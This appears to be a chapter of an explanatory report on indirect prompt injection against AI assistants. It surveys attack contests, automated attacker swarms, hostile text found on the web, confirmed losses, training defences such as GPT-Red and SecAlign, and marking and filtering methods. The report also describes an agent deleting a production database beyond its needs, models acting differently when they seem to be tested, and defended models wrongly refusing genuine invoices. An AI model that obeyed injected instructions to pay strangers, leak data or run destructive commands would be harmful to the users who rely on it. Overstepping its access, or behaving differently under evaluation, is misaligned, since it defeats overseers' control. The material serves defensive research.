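Dziemian and colleagues then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, had a success rate of 0% on Opus 4.5. An attack that beats the strongest model will therefore often work on the others, but an attacker who practises on a weak model may learn little about beating a strong one.

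Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real use, because the participants knew more about their targets than a real attacker would and spread their effort unevenly. They still argue that even a low rate is a meaningful risk for agents that process thousands of outside messages a day, but the risk depends on how many of those messages are hostile.

### Why attempts are not independent

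The simple formula fits the results for Claude Opus 4.5 poorly. The model faced about 12,000 attempts across the 37 scenarios that counted towards its results, or roughly 324 per scenario on average. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 7 of the 37 scenarios should have survived, but 24 did. Participants did not spread their attempts evenly, which may explain part of the gap, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others. An attacker could make well over 139 attempts on a hard scenario without succeeding. An attacker who is free to choose will look for an easy one, so being able to choose the target may help more than being able to retry.

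People also learn from their attempts. One template worked, with minimal changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. For two models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, successes jumped when participants discovered templates of this kind. Four of the five most widely usable templates each came from a single person. This is compatible with the steady growth in successes over the whole contest, because many unsuccessful approaches and a few productive discoveries can average out to a fairly straight line.

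A success also improves the odds of the next attempt. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, so an attacker who has found such a text no longer faces odds of 1 in 200. Finding it is difficult and expensive, and much of the cost depends on who or what does the searching.

### Automated attackers

By 2026 there was some reason to think the search had become too hard. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reports that fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Attacks saved from the Arena succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Kurakin and colleagues take this as a sign that human contests are close to saturation. The low success rate is weaker evidence of this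 than it seems, because the saved attacks were also fixed, and people who could adapt them to the new models might do better.

Seven models were tested against an automated attacker, a group of AI agents that search for injections together. The attacker had up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. Its goal was always to trigger a tool call unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure while the model was booking a tutoring session. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt by the strongest attacker, which ran on Gemini 4 Argon.

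| Model under attack | Resisted the first 150 attempts | Resisted at full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 1 |

These are rates by test case, so nobody should set the 34% of scenarios in which Argon failed beside the Arena's 0.5% of attempts.

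The figures allow a rough check of the formula. Argon resisted 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios. If the attempts were independent, each had about a 0.09% chance of success, and Argon should have resisted 320 attempts in 74% of scenarios. It resisted in 66%. The same calculation for Gemini 3.8 Flash predicts 10%, which matches the observed figure. The formula seems to work quite well here, although later attempts against Argon did somewhat better than early ones. The attacker could have learned as it went, but with only 100 scenarios, some of the difference could be chance.

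The results depended heavily on the attacker's strength. When the attacker ran on one of three weaker Gemini models, Argon resisted the first 150 attempts in every scenario, although another set of results in the same study gives 99.1% for one of the three. As attackers, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, whose parameters are openly available, broke Argon in about 3% of scenarios. For now, beating the best defender often seems to require an attacker of similar ability. Google's researchers also ran Argon without its usual safety classifiers, which a criminal who rented it would presumably have to get past first. This barrier will shrink as models of similar strength become available without such checks.

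Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models, so the table describes the models alone. In a smaller test, they left Google's outside defences on and attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 scenarios from an older benchmark, using an attacker that ran on GLM-5.3. It succeeded in 6 of them within 25 attempts. The scenarios and the number of attempts differed between the tests, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the defences helped.

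Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals so that they could measure whether a model follows the right person's instructions separately from whether it recognises a crime. Their results may therefore overstate the danger for actions that look plainly criminal, though paying an invoice does not look criminal. None of the seven models they tested came from Anthropic or OpenAI, whose models had done best in the Arena.

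### Hostile text on the web

Laboratory tests measure what a determined attacker can achieve. To find out what people attempt in practice, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases and then checked the matches, many of which were articles or tutorials about prompt injection. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

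The site's own operator had put the text there in about 81% of cases, and only 2% came from comments and other user contributions. Two search engines for internet-connected machines supplied further examples, bringing the total to 15,387. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them by apparent purpose, and some had more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
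| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Expose visitors that are AI bots | 3,096 |
| Override the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source, website or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Many of the people who wrote these injections seem to have been defending their sites against automated collection. A few had worse intentions, and 157 injections in the disruption category tried to get an agent to run destructive commands, such as deleting a database.

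Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked. They chose 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, supplying each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate reached 8% for small models given the page as plain text and was 0.6% for closed models, such as GPT, across all formats. In six runs, a model pointed out the hostile instruction and followed it anyway. None of the models had tools, so the test is weak evidence of whether an agent would have taken a harmful action.

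The count is a minimum because a search for known English phrases misses disguised text and other languages, and a site can show an injection to AI agents but not to an archive's crawler. For the bookkeeper, the larger omission is private email, which a crawl of the public web doesn't include.

Google ran a similar search of Common Crawl and found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results, and notices meant to deter AI agents. The few attempts at data theft were crude, and Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. It found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, but did not give the underlying counts, so the increase may represent a small number of pages. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

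Security companies that monitor their customers' traffic describe a more active threat. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research arm Unit 42, describes malicious sites that tried to trigger payments, leak information or destroy data. One scam product page contained hidden text meant to persuade an automated reviewer to approve its advertisement. Unit 42 calls such attacks "actively weaponized", but it ranks their severity by what the attacker wanted and knew of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack had fooled a deployed ad reviewer.

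Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) gives a much higher figure. Detections of longer malicious texts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of the prompts the company observed. Check Point associates longer texts with indirect injection, but length is only a clue to the kind of attack. The figure also counts detections by a company that sells protection, while Khodayari and colleagues checked their matches by hand. Both figures could be right, because Check Point looked at prompts and Khodayari and colleagues looked at public pages. The rise is still worth taking seriously, because prompts in use are closer to the bookkeeper's situation than archived pages are.

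### Confirmed losses

There is less evidence of actual harm. Darktrace, a security company, reports a handful of documented victims in a French-language post, *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026). Most reported losses involve cryptocurrency, where transfers are quick and hard to reverse. AMBCrypto describes an attack on an AI agent in a system called Bankr, in which injected text led to a transfer of tokens that the attacker quickly sold. Rescana, another security company, says Zscaler and others have confirmed that agents sent payments to attackers' wallets after reading hostile web pages, but this account is second-hand.

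Public incident records need careful reading. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in an automatically generated incident monitor, concerns flaws that a security firm found in AI agents from Microsoft and Salesforce. Both companies released patches. The entry describes what an attacker could have done and lists no victim. Agents can also cause damage without an attacker. According to Giskard (2026), a coding agent deleted a startup's production database and all its backups in nine seconds in April 2026 because it had more access than it needed.

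*Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reports that the company's cloud service answered some ordinary requests with text addressed to AI agents. The text asked for the user's login name, internet address and project details, and for the agent's own instructions. A developer noticed and supplied nothing. Alibaba Cloud called the text a measure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop sending such prompts. There is no sign that any agent complied, and the company has not said whether it received any data. Checking the sender would not have helped, because the text came from a supplier the developer had chosen, over a connection with a valid security certificate.

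One explanation for the small number of losses is that criminals have better options. Proofpoint suspects they have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people remains so effective. Another is that victims do not recognise what happened. A firm whose assistant pays the wrong account may record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud, and the Arena showed that an agent's reply can conceal an attack. Nobody has the data to show how much each explanation contributes. Neither would mean that the assistants are hard to attack, so even though the low count suggests few attacks today, it is a poor reason to connect a payment tool without other protection.

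### Advantages for the defender

Failed attempts can give the attacker away, a risk left out of the asymmetry argument. A malicious email that fails remains in the mailbox, and the application can log what the agent did after reading it. In tests by Khodayari and colleagues, closed models pointed out the injection in 25% of runs. If a defender had the same 25% chance of noticing each attempt, independent of the others, they would miss all ten of ten attempts less than 6% of the time.

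Detection changes the arithmetic if somebody acts on it. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, gets the attacker caught and shut out with probability q, and otherwise has no effect. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then

p / (p + q)

With p at 0.5% and q at 25%, the attacker's overall chance of success is about 2%, however many attempts they make. If q is also only 0.5%, the chance is 50%. The 25% comes from fairly crude injections, and a skilled attacker would write something less conspicuous. An attacker might also return under a new address, or send one message to each of a thousand firms, each of which would see only a single odd email. A model maker or platform that serves many of those firms is better placed to notice the pattern.

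Limiting an assistant's access reduces the value of a successful attack. If the assistant can pay no more than $200 without a person's approval, an attempt with a 0.5% chance of success is worth at most $1 on average. The limit may make the firm a poor target, even though it doesn't make the model harder to fool.

A supplier can also fix a fault for all its customers at once, as Microsoft and Salesforce did. When the Arena researchers reran their saved attacks, the attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But attackers can share their discoveries too, and a firm that runs its own copy of an open model has to install the improved version itself. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) describes indirect injection as constantly evolving and "not the kind of technical problem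 you 'solve' and move on".

Finally, a remote attacker often gets little feedback. A stranger who emails the firm doesn't see the assistant's reply and may not know that the firm has an assistant. Kurakin and colleagues found that letting one of the weaker attackers read Argon's reasoning as well as its actions reduced the share of scenarios in which Argon resisted 150 attempts from 100% to 92%.

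An attacker can get around much of this by practising elsewhere. Anyone can subscribe to a commercial assistant, fill a test mailbox with invented invoices and make hundreds of attempts without alerting the firm, though the supplier might notice. If the resulting texts are as repeatable as those in the Arena, the firm may see only one or two messages before one works. But the practice copy won't match the firm's assistant exactly. The attacker has to guess what else is in the mailbox, how the bookkeeper will word her request and which payments the assistant may make, and a wrong guess could make an attack fail even if it worked every time in practice.

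## Training models to resist injected instructions

Even a practised attacker's success depends on how readily the model follows a stranger's instructions. Model makers try to weaken this tendency by training the model on many examples of injected instructions until it ignores most of them. This gives every application that uses the model some protection, with no extra work by its developer.

### An order of priority

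Before a maker can train a model to ignore the wrong instructions, it needs a rule about whose instructions count. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), a paper from OpenAI, proposed ranking text by its source. A later OpenAI paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), lists the levels from highest to lowest as system messages, developer messages, user messages and tool responses. The model should follow both instructions when they are compatible. If they conflict, it should follow the higher-ranking one and work out how to finish the task within that limit.

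Suppose the email assistant's developer has told it to write only in English. If the bookkeeper asks for short replies, the assistant can follow both instructions. If she asks for a reply in French, it should follow the developer's rule. The stranger's message arrives as a tool result, so the bookkeeper's request takes priority over an instruction in the message to pay another account, and the assistant should still pay the print shop.

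The 2024 researchers built training examples for both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different levels. The correct answer was a poem that satisfied every part. For conflicts, they added a low-ranking instruction that contradicted a higher one and trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower one.

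"The Instruction Hierarchy" treats any instruction in a tool result as conflicting with higher-priority instructions. That makes training examples easy to label, but it could also teach an agent to ignore a to-do list that its user has asked it to work through. The hierarchy determines which instruction takes priority in a conflict, but the model also needs a way to tell whether the instructions conflict.

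OpenAI now also trains on rules that a program can check. A high-ranking message might tell the model never to reveal a PIN, or to put its answer in a fixed format, and an attacker model then writes a lower-ranking message to make it break the rule. Automatic checking makes it practical to train on many examples, but the programs apply rules literally. In one case the rule banned symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the checker would count as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attacker models commonly use such edge cases. Some of the recorded successes therefore exploit loopholes in the wording of a rule and would be of little use to someone trying to steal information.

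### Separate channels for instructions and data

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley based StruQ, a 2024 method, on the parameterised query. StruQ gives the model its instructions and its data in two parts, separated by special tokens. Software in front of the model deletes those tokens from the data, so an attacker cannot use them to fake the start of a new instruction. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on examples, some of which had an injected instruction in the data and a correct answer that did not follow it.

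A database enforces the division between command and value, but a model still has to learn what the division means. As He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *PIPETTE*, this kind of fine-tuning teaches the model to act on contaminated input as it would on clean input. Training minimises

−E[ Σ log π(a_t | H′_t) ]

where a_t is the action the model would take at step t if nobody had tampered with the input, H′_t is everything it has read by then, including the injected text, and π is the probability it gives to that action. The sum runs over the steps of a task, and E is the average over examples. The quantity is small when the correct actions remain likely despite the injection.

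SecAlign, a successor to StruQ, also shows the model the wrong answer. Each example pairs a preferred answer y⁺, which does what the user asked, with a hijacked answer y⁻, which does what the attacker asked. In the invoice case, y⁺ would pay the print shop and y⁻ the stranger. Training minimises

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

where x is the input, π₀ is the model before this training, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the model responds to each pair. The quantity falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely, and the hijacked one less likely, than they were under the original model. Meta SecAlign applied the method to larger, openly available Llama models and added a separate message type for untrusted data.

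These methods stopped most fixed attacks in their original tests, but adaptive attackers later broke both StruQ and Meta SecAlign. He and colleagues point to one probable weakness in the training, which used templates or hand-designed injections for all three methods. A model can learn to recognise that style of attack and still obey injections written differently.

### An attacker and a defender in the same training run

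Adversarial training is meant to supply more varied and more difficult examples. The maker searches for attacks that work, trains the model to resist them and then searches again. Google uses specialised teams for this search alongside automated methods, but people cannot write attacks as fast as large-scale training uses them up. Wallace and colleagues warn that a model trained on a small collection quickly overfits, learning those particular attacks and staying vulnerable to others.

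OpenAI built GPT-Red, a model that looks for successful attacks, to provide a larger supply. It trained GPT-Red alongside several defender models in a repeating loop:

1. The training software picks an ordinary task, such as answering a question from a mailbox, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly write, usually one tool result, and gives the attacker a goal, such as leaking simulated private data.
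3. The attacker drafts a text, tries it on the defender and revises it before submitting a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject the text if it breaks the rules, for example by altering something that a real outsider could not reach.
5. The defender continues the task with the submitted text in place.
6. The attacker earns a reward for reaching its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task. The software then updates both models.

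The defender's reward has to include the user's task, or the model could succeed by refusing to do anything. He and colleagues write a reward of this kind as r = U(1 − A), where U is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. An assistant asked to pay an invoice scores zero if it follows an injected instruction to pay a stranger, and also if it sees something suspicious and leaves the invoice unpaid.

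In smaller experiments, OpenAI compared this loop with training against an attacker that never learned. Defenders that faced a learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust, even when the unchanging attacker could test and revise its drafts. When the learning attacker faced only one defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding more defenders forced it to find the particular weaknesses of each, and attacks it found against one model did not always work on the rest.

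OpenAI trained the full version of GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it spends on the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI reports that, against the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena and humans in 13%. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because GPT-Red could try its drafts on GPT-5.1, while the human attacks came from a saved collection. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

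Practice on a copy can also carry over well to a real target. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description and a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. After practising on the simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. Few criminals would have such a good copy of the assistant they wanted to attack, but a former employee or a customer of the same supplier might.

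### What GPT-5.6 learned

OpenAI had used earlier versions of this attacker since GPT-5.2, and it used GPT-Red itself to train GPT-5.6. The results depend heavily on the test:

- In a rerun of the Arena setting with GPT-Red as the attacker, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded on average. GPT-5.6 had no outside safeguards in this test, so Wallace and colleagues regard the figure as higher than real attackers would achieve.
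- On attacks, datasets and domains kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. These tests included the stronger half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks, after training on the weaker half, and the whole field of agentic coding.
- On saved attacks by people in the Arena, GPT-5.6 resisted everything, once OpenAI had corrected one wrongly graded case.
- On direct injections that imitate a model's own reasoning, resistance was 95.9%, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

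The perfect score on human attacks is the least informative of these results, because the attacks were fixed and recent models from other makers also resist nearly all of the Arena's saved attacks. The held-out tests better indicate how the model handles new kinds of attack, and on some of them it failed almost half the cases. Some of those failures may be errors in the tests, since Wallace and colleagues say that mislabelled or ambiguous cases sometimes make a perfect score impossible for any model.

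GPT-Red generated many of the attacks used in both training and testing, so an attacker with a different approach might do better against GPT-5.6. GPT-Red has also had less training on images and on conversations with several turns, so its results are less reliable for an assistant that reads scanned invoices. Wallace and colleagues expect the loop to keep producing stronger attackers and defenders, but write that "robustness remains far from solved".

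### When more attacks teach less

Rewarding an automated attacker only for success does little to encourage varied methods. He et al. tested whether this matters for defence, using two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, and two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each tool against each model on 560 practice tasks and kept every injection that worked. They then trained the models on these collections, either by fine-tuning on correct actions or by reinforcement learning with the reward r = U(1 − A).

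PISmith succeeded against Qwen in 69% of the practice tasks and collected 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33% and collected 4,282. He and colleagues tested the trained models on 40 new cases with three attacks not used in training, two of them adaptive. The table gives the success rate by test case for the most successful of the three attacks, and utility on 97 ordinary tasks, all in per cent.

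| Model and training method | Attack success: RL-Hammer set | Attack success: PISmith set | Utility before training | Utility: RL-Hammer set | Utility: PISmith set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 27.5 | 47.5 | 62 | 55 | 61 |
| Qwen, fine-tuning | 15.0 | 12.5 | 62 | 49 | 54 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 25.0 | 27.5 | 40 | 30 | 26 |
| Llama, fine-tuning | 15.0 | 20.0 | 40 | 15 | 16 |

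In three of the four settings, the model trained on PISmith's larger collection was easier to hijack. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, a news report on the study, notes that simple attacks had already succeeded against an unprotected Qwen in all 40 cases. The hijacking rates would therefore probably be lower on an average task.

The comparison is weaker than "three out of four" suggests. Each of the 40 cases counts for 2.5 percentage points, so the two Llama results rest on differences of one and two cases. The two Llama collections were also nearly the same size, at 1,671 and 1,783 injections, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of a larger collection. Most of the evidence comes from a single pair of models, where attacks hijacked one model in 19 cases and the other in 11. The more vulnerable model also completed more of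 its ordinary tasks, so the other may have been safer partly because it was more cautious. The study gives good reason to doubt that a larger collection of attacks must produce a safer model, but only modest evidence that it produces a worse one.

He and colleagues think the larger collection was repetitive. Both tools had features to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording, and an attacker can satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. To compare strategies instead, the researchers used a language model to describe how each injection redirected the agent, then reduced thousands of descriptions to a short list of strategies. They scored from 0 to 1 how fully the strategies in a collection could explain attacks from an unrelated source. Although both tools kept adding successful attacks, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at around 0.20 on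 Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stagnated or drifted down after the early stages.

Their own system, PIPETTE, pays the attacker an additional reward for novelty:

r = A(1 − ES)

Here A is 1 if the attack works, and ES is the score for how well strategies already on the list explain it, so rewording an old success earns almost no reward. With this reward, the score on unrelated attacks rose to about 0.60 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama. Adaptive attacks succeeded against models trained with PIPETTE in at most 10% of the 40 cases, and Qwen completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%. PIPETTE also changed how the defender learns, for example by having it reason about whether an action serves the user before taking it, so not all of the improvement is evidence that varied attacks help.

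OpenAI saw the same narrowing of attacks when it trained GPT-Red against a single defender, using far larger models and a different method. This makes the explanation more believable than the 40 test cases alone could. The narrowing also makes a supplier's claim about the number of attacks in its training set hard to interpret, since thousands of them may be variations on one trick.

### Figures from the model makers

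Makers publish many of their test results in system cards, which accompany a model and describe how it behaved in safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, covers the versions of GPT-6 that ChatGPT offered to paying and free users. Sol resisted 99.99% of attacks in tests of the instruction hierarchy and Luna resisted 99.79%, as the journalist 鲍 reported in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. They resisted 97.13% and 95.80% of indirect injections. OpenAI used GPT-Red for these tests. If it also kept its GPT-5.6 measure from the Arena setting, about 3% of indirect attempts on Sol and 4% on Luna succeeded.

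GPT-5.6 showed the same gap between direct and indirect attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Part of the reason may be that indirect injections are harder to handle. A model can often refuse a hostile user's request, but when the hostile text is in an email that the user needs, the model has to ignore that text and use the rest.

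Anthropic reported in its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside AI security company. The two models perform alike on such tests. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency's summary of the card, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, down from 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released a successor, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

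The 0.41% could be the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded or the share of individual attempts that succeeded. If it is the share of scenarios, nearly every scenario withstood 200 attempts. If it is the share of attempts, and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 200 would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer choosing a model needs to know which it is, but can't tell from a summary page that gives only the percentage.

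The success rate of attacks can vary greatly with the number of attempts and the presence of safeguards. According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February 2026 system card, a single attempt on one of the company's models succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had succeeded at the initial rate, 200 attempts would have broken nearly every scenario, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others, as in the Arena.

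For Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the DeepMind study of automated attackers reports the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 320 attempts. The table lists these figures together to show how little they have in common.

| Model | Success rate for attacks | What the rate counts | Outside safeguards | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Under 4% | Attempts | Off | GPT-Red |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | Probably attempts | Not specified | GPT-Red |
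| Claude Fable 5, coding | 0.41% | Attempts or scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario | Not specified | Adaptive |
| Claude model of February 2026 | 78.6% | Cases broken by the 200th attempt | Off | Repeated attempts |
| The same Claude model | 57.1% | Cases broken by the 200th attempt | On | Repeated attempts |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 34% | Scenarios broken within 320 attempts | Off | A group of AI agents |

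These results do not show whether GPT-6 Sol or Argon is safer. Sol's 2.87% is about a twelfth of Argon's 34%, but Sol's figure is per attempt and Argon's covers many attempts. If the attempts on Argon had been independent and equally likely to succeed, its 34% would correspond to about 0.13% per attempt, well below Sol's rate. That comparison is also unreliable, because GPT-Red could test its drafts before submitting them, so one of its attempts may represent more work than one attempt on Argon. Each maker also chose its own scenarios and attacker goals, and these differed.

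A fair ranking would need the same attackers, scenarios and number of attempts for every model, with outside safeguards either on for all or off for all. The Arena came close, but the models it compared are now out of date.

### What a low rate leaves open

Only the maker of a closed model can train it to resist injected instructions. A developer who rents the model can write a better system prompt but cannot change the parameters or run the model through thousands of hours of attack and defence. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can train an open model further, as He and colleagues did. Most firms of the bookkeeper's size have neither, so they will get whatever resistance their supplier's model has.

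A model's resistance to injected instructions can change with each version. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw resistance to jailbreaks decline while preparing these models and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Jailbreaks and injections are different attacks, but the example shows that a newer model may not be stronger in every respect. A developer who switches versions should repeat the security tests.

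Training can also make a model mistake harmless text for an attack. In the study by He and colleagues, Llama lost more than half its utility after fine-tuning. 鲍 reports a milder effect in OpenAI's newer models, which sometimes mistook an obstacle in a test for a prompt injection. An assistant that makes this kind of mistake might refuse to pay a genuine invoice because the supplier had written "please pay promptly" on it.

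Even a perfect test score leaves room for failure. Suppose a model resists all of n independent attacks. The highest failure rate p that remains compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p of roughly 3/n. After 1,000 attacks without a failure, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or three successes in every 1,000 similar attacks. The calculation covers only attacks drawn from the same source as the test. An attacker looks for something the test left out, and no number of repetitions can rule that out.

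Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, attacks will succeed less often in the test than in an ordinary mailbox. Nobody has shown that this happens with prompt injection, but it becomes harder to rule out as models get better at spotting tests.

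For the invoice assistant, a well-trained model makes the stranger's first message much less likely to work, and it may make an attack take enough effort that some criminals choose other targets. The application still has to label the stranger's message as outside material, because a model that gives tool results the lowest priority offers less protection if the developer pastes the email into the user's request.

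## Marking and filtering text

A developer who rents a model still controls its input and what happens to its output. The developer can mark a stranger's message as outside text, inspect it before the model reads it, and inspect the model's reply or tool call before the application sends or runs it.

### Marking untrusted text

The simplest marker is a delimiter, a symbol placed before and after the untrusted passage, with a line in the system prompt telling the model not to obey anything between the two symbols. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) groups this with two stronger methods under the name spotlighting. In datamarking, the application puts a special character between all the words of the passage. In encoding, it converts the passage into a code such as base64, which the model decodes as it reads. The bookkeeper's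 request stays in ordinary text in all three methods.

Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested these methods on 1,000 documents containing variations of one simple attack, which told the model to drop its task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 summarised the documents without a defence, the attack succeeded on 50% to 60% of them. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to about 3%, and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did not harm performance on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 much worse at its tasks, but GPT-4 could still mostly do them.

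They advise against delimiters, because an attacker who learns which symbols the application uses can put them in a message. An application can avoid this by choosing a new marker at random for every call. Five characters drawn from a set of 30 give about 24 million possible markers, so an attacker is very unlikely to guess the right one. But as with ASIDE's rotation, the model can still obey instructions in a marked passage even when nobody has forged the marking.

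Hines and colleagues compare spotlighting to the way old telephone networks sent control tones down the same line as callers' voices, but at different frequencies. This kept ordinary speech from interfering with the controls, but it didn't stop people from generating the tones themselves to get free calls. Telephone companies eventually moved the controls to a separate channel, which current language models do not have.

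The 2024 figures are mainly of historical interest, because they come from old models and one crude attack. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a version of marking that inserts a special token every eight characters. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, it reduced the success rate of three kinds of automated attack from 88–99% of test cases to 3–33%. On Gemini 2.0, the same idea was only marginally successful, even though nobody had adapted the attacks to it, so a developer who changes models can't assume that a marking scheme will keep working. The researchers concluded that their version worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the hostile text, and they expect it to work less well in languages such as Chinese, where one character can carry the meaning of a word.

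### Repeating the request and rewriting the message

*RAISED* (2026) describes another method, in which the application reminds the model of its task by restating the user's original request in a new user message after every tool result. The input grows longer with every tool call, but the method needs no training and no second model.

Some evidence suggests that the position of such a reminder matters. Shi and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a description of prompt injection and how to handle it. The attack success rate was still 98% when the description was in the system prompt, ahead of the email. It fell to 63% when the description came after the email, and to 20% with a single worked example in the same place. The later position also reduced a quality score for summaries of harmless email from 0.29 to 0.20 or lower. Repeating "pay the print shop's invoice" also does not specify which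 account is the right one.

An application can also have a second model paraphrase the message before the main model sees it. Many attacks depend on exact wording, so a paraphrase may break them. On the two Gemini 1.5 models, Shi and colleagues found that paraphrasing reduced the success rate of two kinds of attack to 1% or less, and of a third to between 36% and 40%. On Gemini 2.0, it helped only marginally. Paraphrasing did not make summaries worse, but the researchers warn that it could lose details from a complicated text. This matters for documents such as invoices, which consist largely of details. Paraphrasing also delays every task, because the main model has to wait for the rewritten text.

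### Small classifiers

Most input filters are classifiers, small models trained on examples of hostile and harmless text. A classifier scores how likely a passage, often of no more than 512 tokens, is to be an injection. The application blocks the passage if the score is above a threshold. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) timed its classifier, since renamed PIGuard, at about 15 milliseconds per passage, compared with nearly eight seconds for GPT-4o.

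Many early classifiers had learned to treat particular words as signs of an attack. Li and Liu wrote 339 harmless sentences containing words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore", and called the collection NotInject. Meta's first Prompt Guard wrongly flagged 99% of them, and a widely used filter from the company ProtectAI flagged 43%. To fix this in their own classifier, Li and Liu fed it every token in its vocabulary separately, noted which ones it flagged, and added 1,000 harmless sentences containing those tokens to its training data. It then flagged 13% of NotInject and caught 77% of real attacks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports false alarm rates from zero to about 11% on NotInject for more recent safety filters.

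But an agent mostly reads calendar entries, lists of transactions and confirmations, which look little like the sentences in NotInject. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 filters on such material. He took AgentDojo and τ-bench, two benchmarks of simulated office and customer service tasks, and ran the correct tool calls for each task without a model, so he knew the results were harmless. He then planted published attacks and ran the calls again. For comparison, he used BIPIA, an older collection of emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions.

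The table gives results for five of the filters, in per cent. To compare detection, Liu set each filter's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. The last column uses each filter's default threshold and counts a task as stopped if the filter flags any of the task's tool results.

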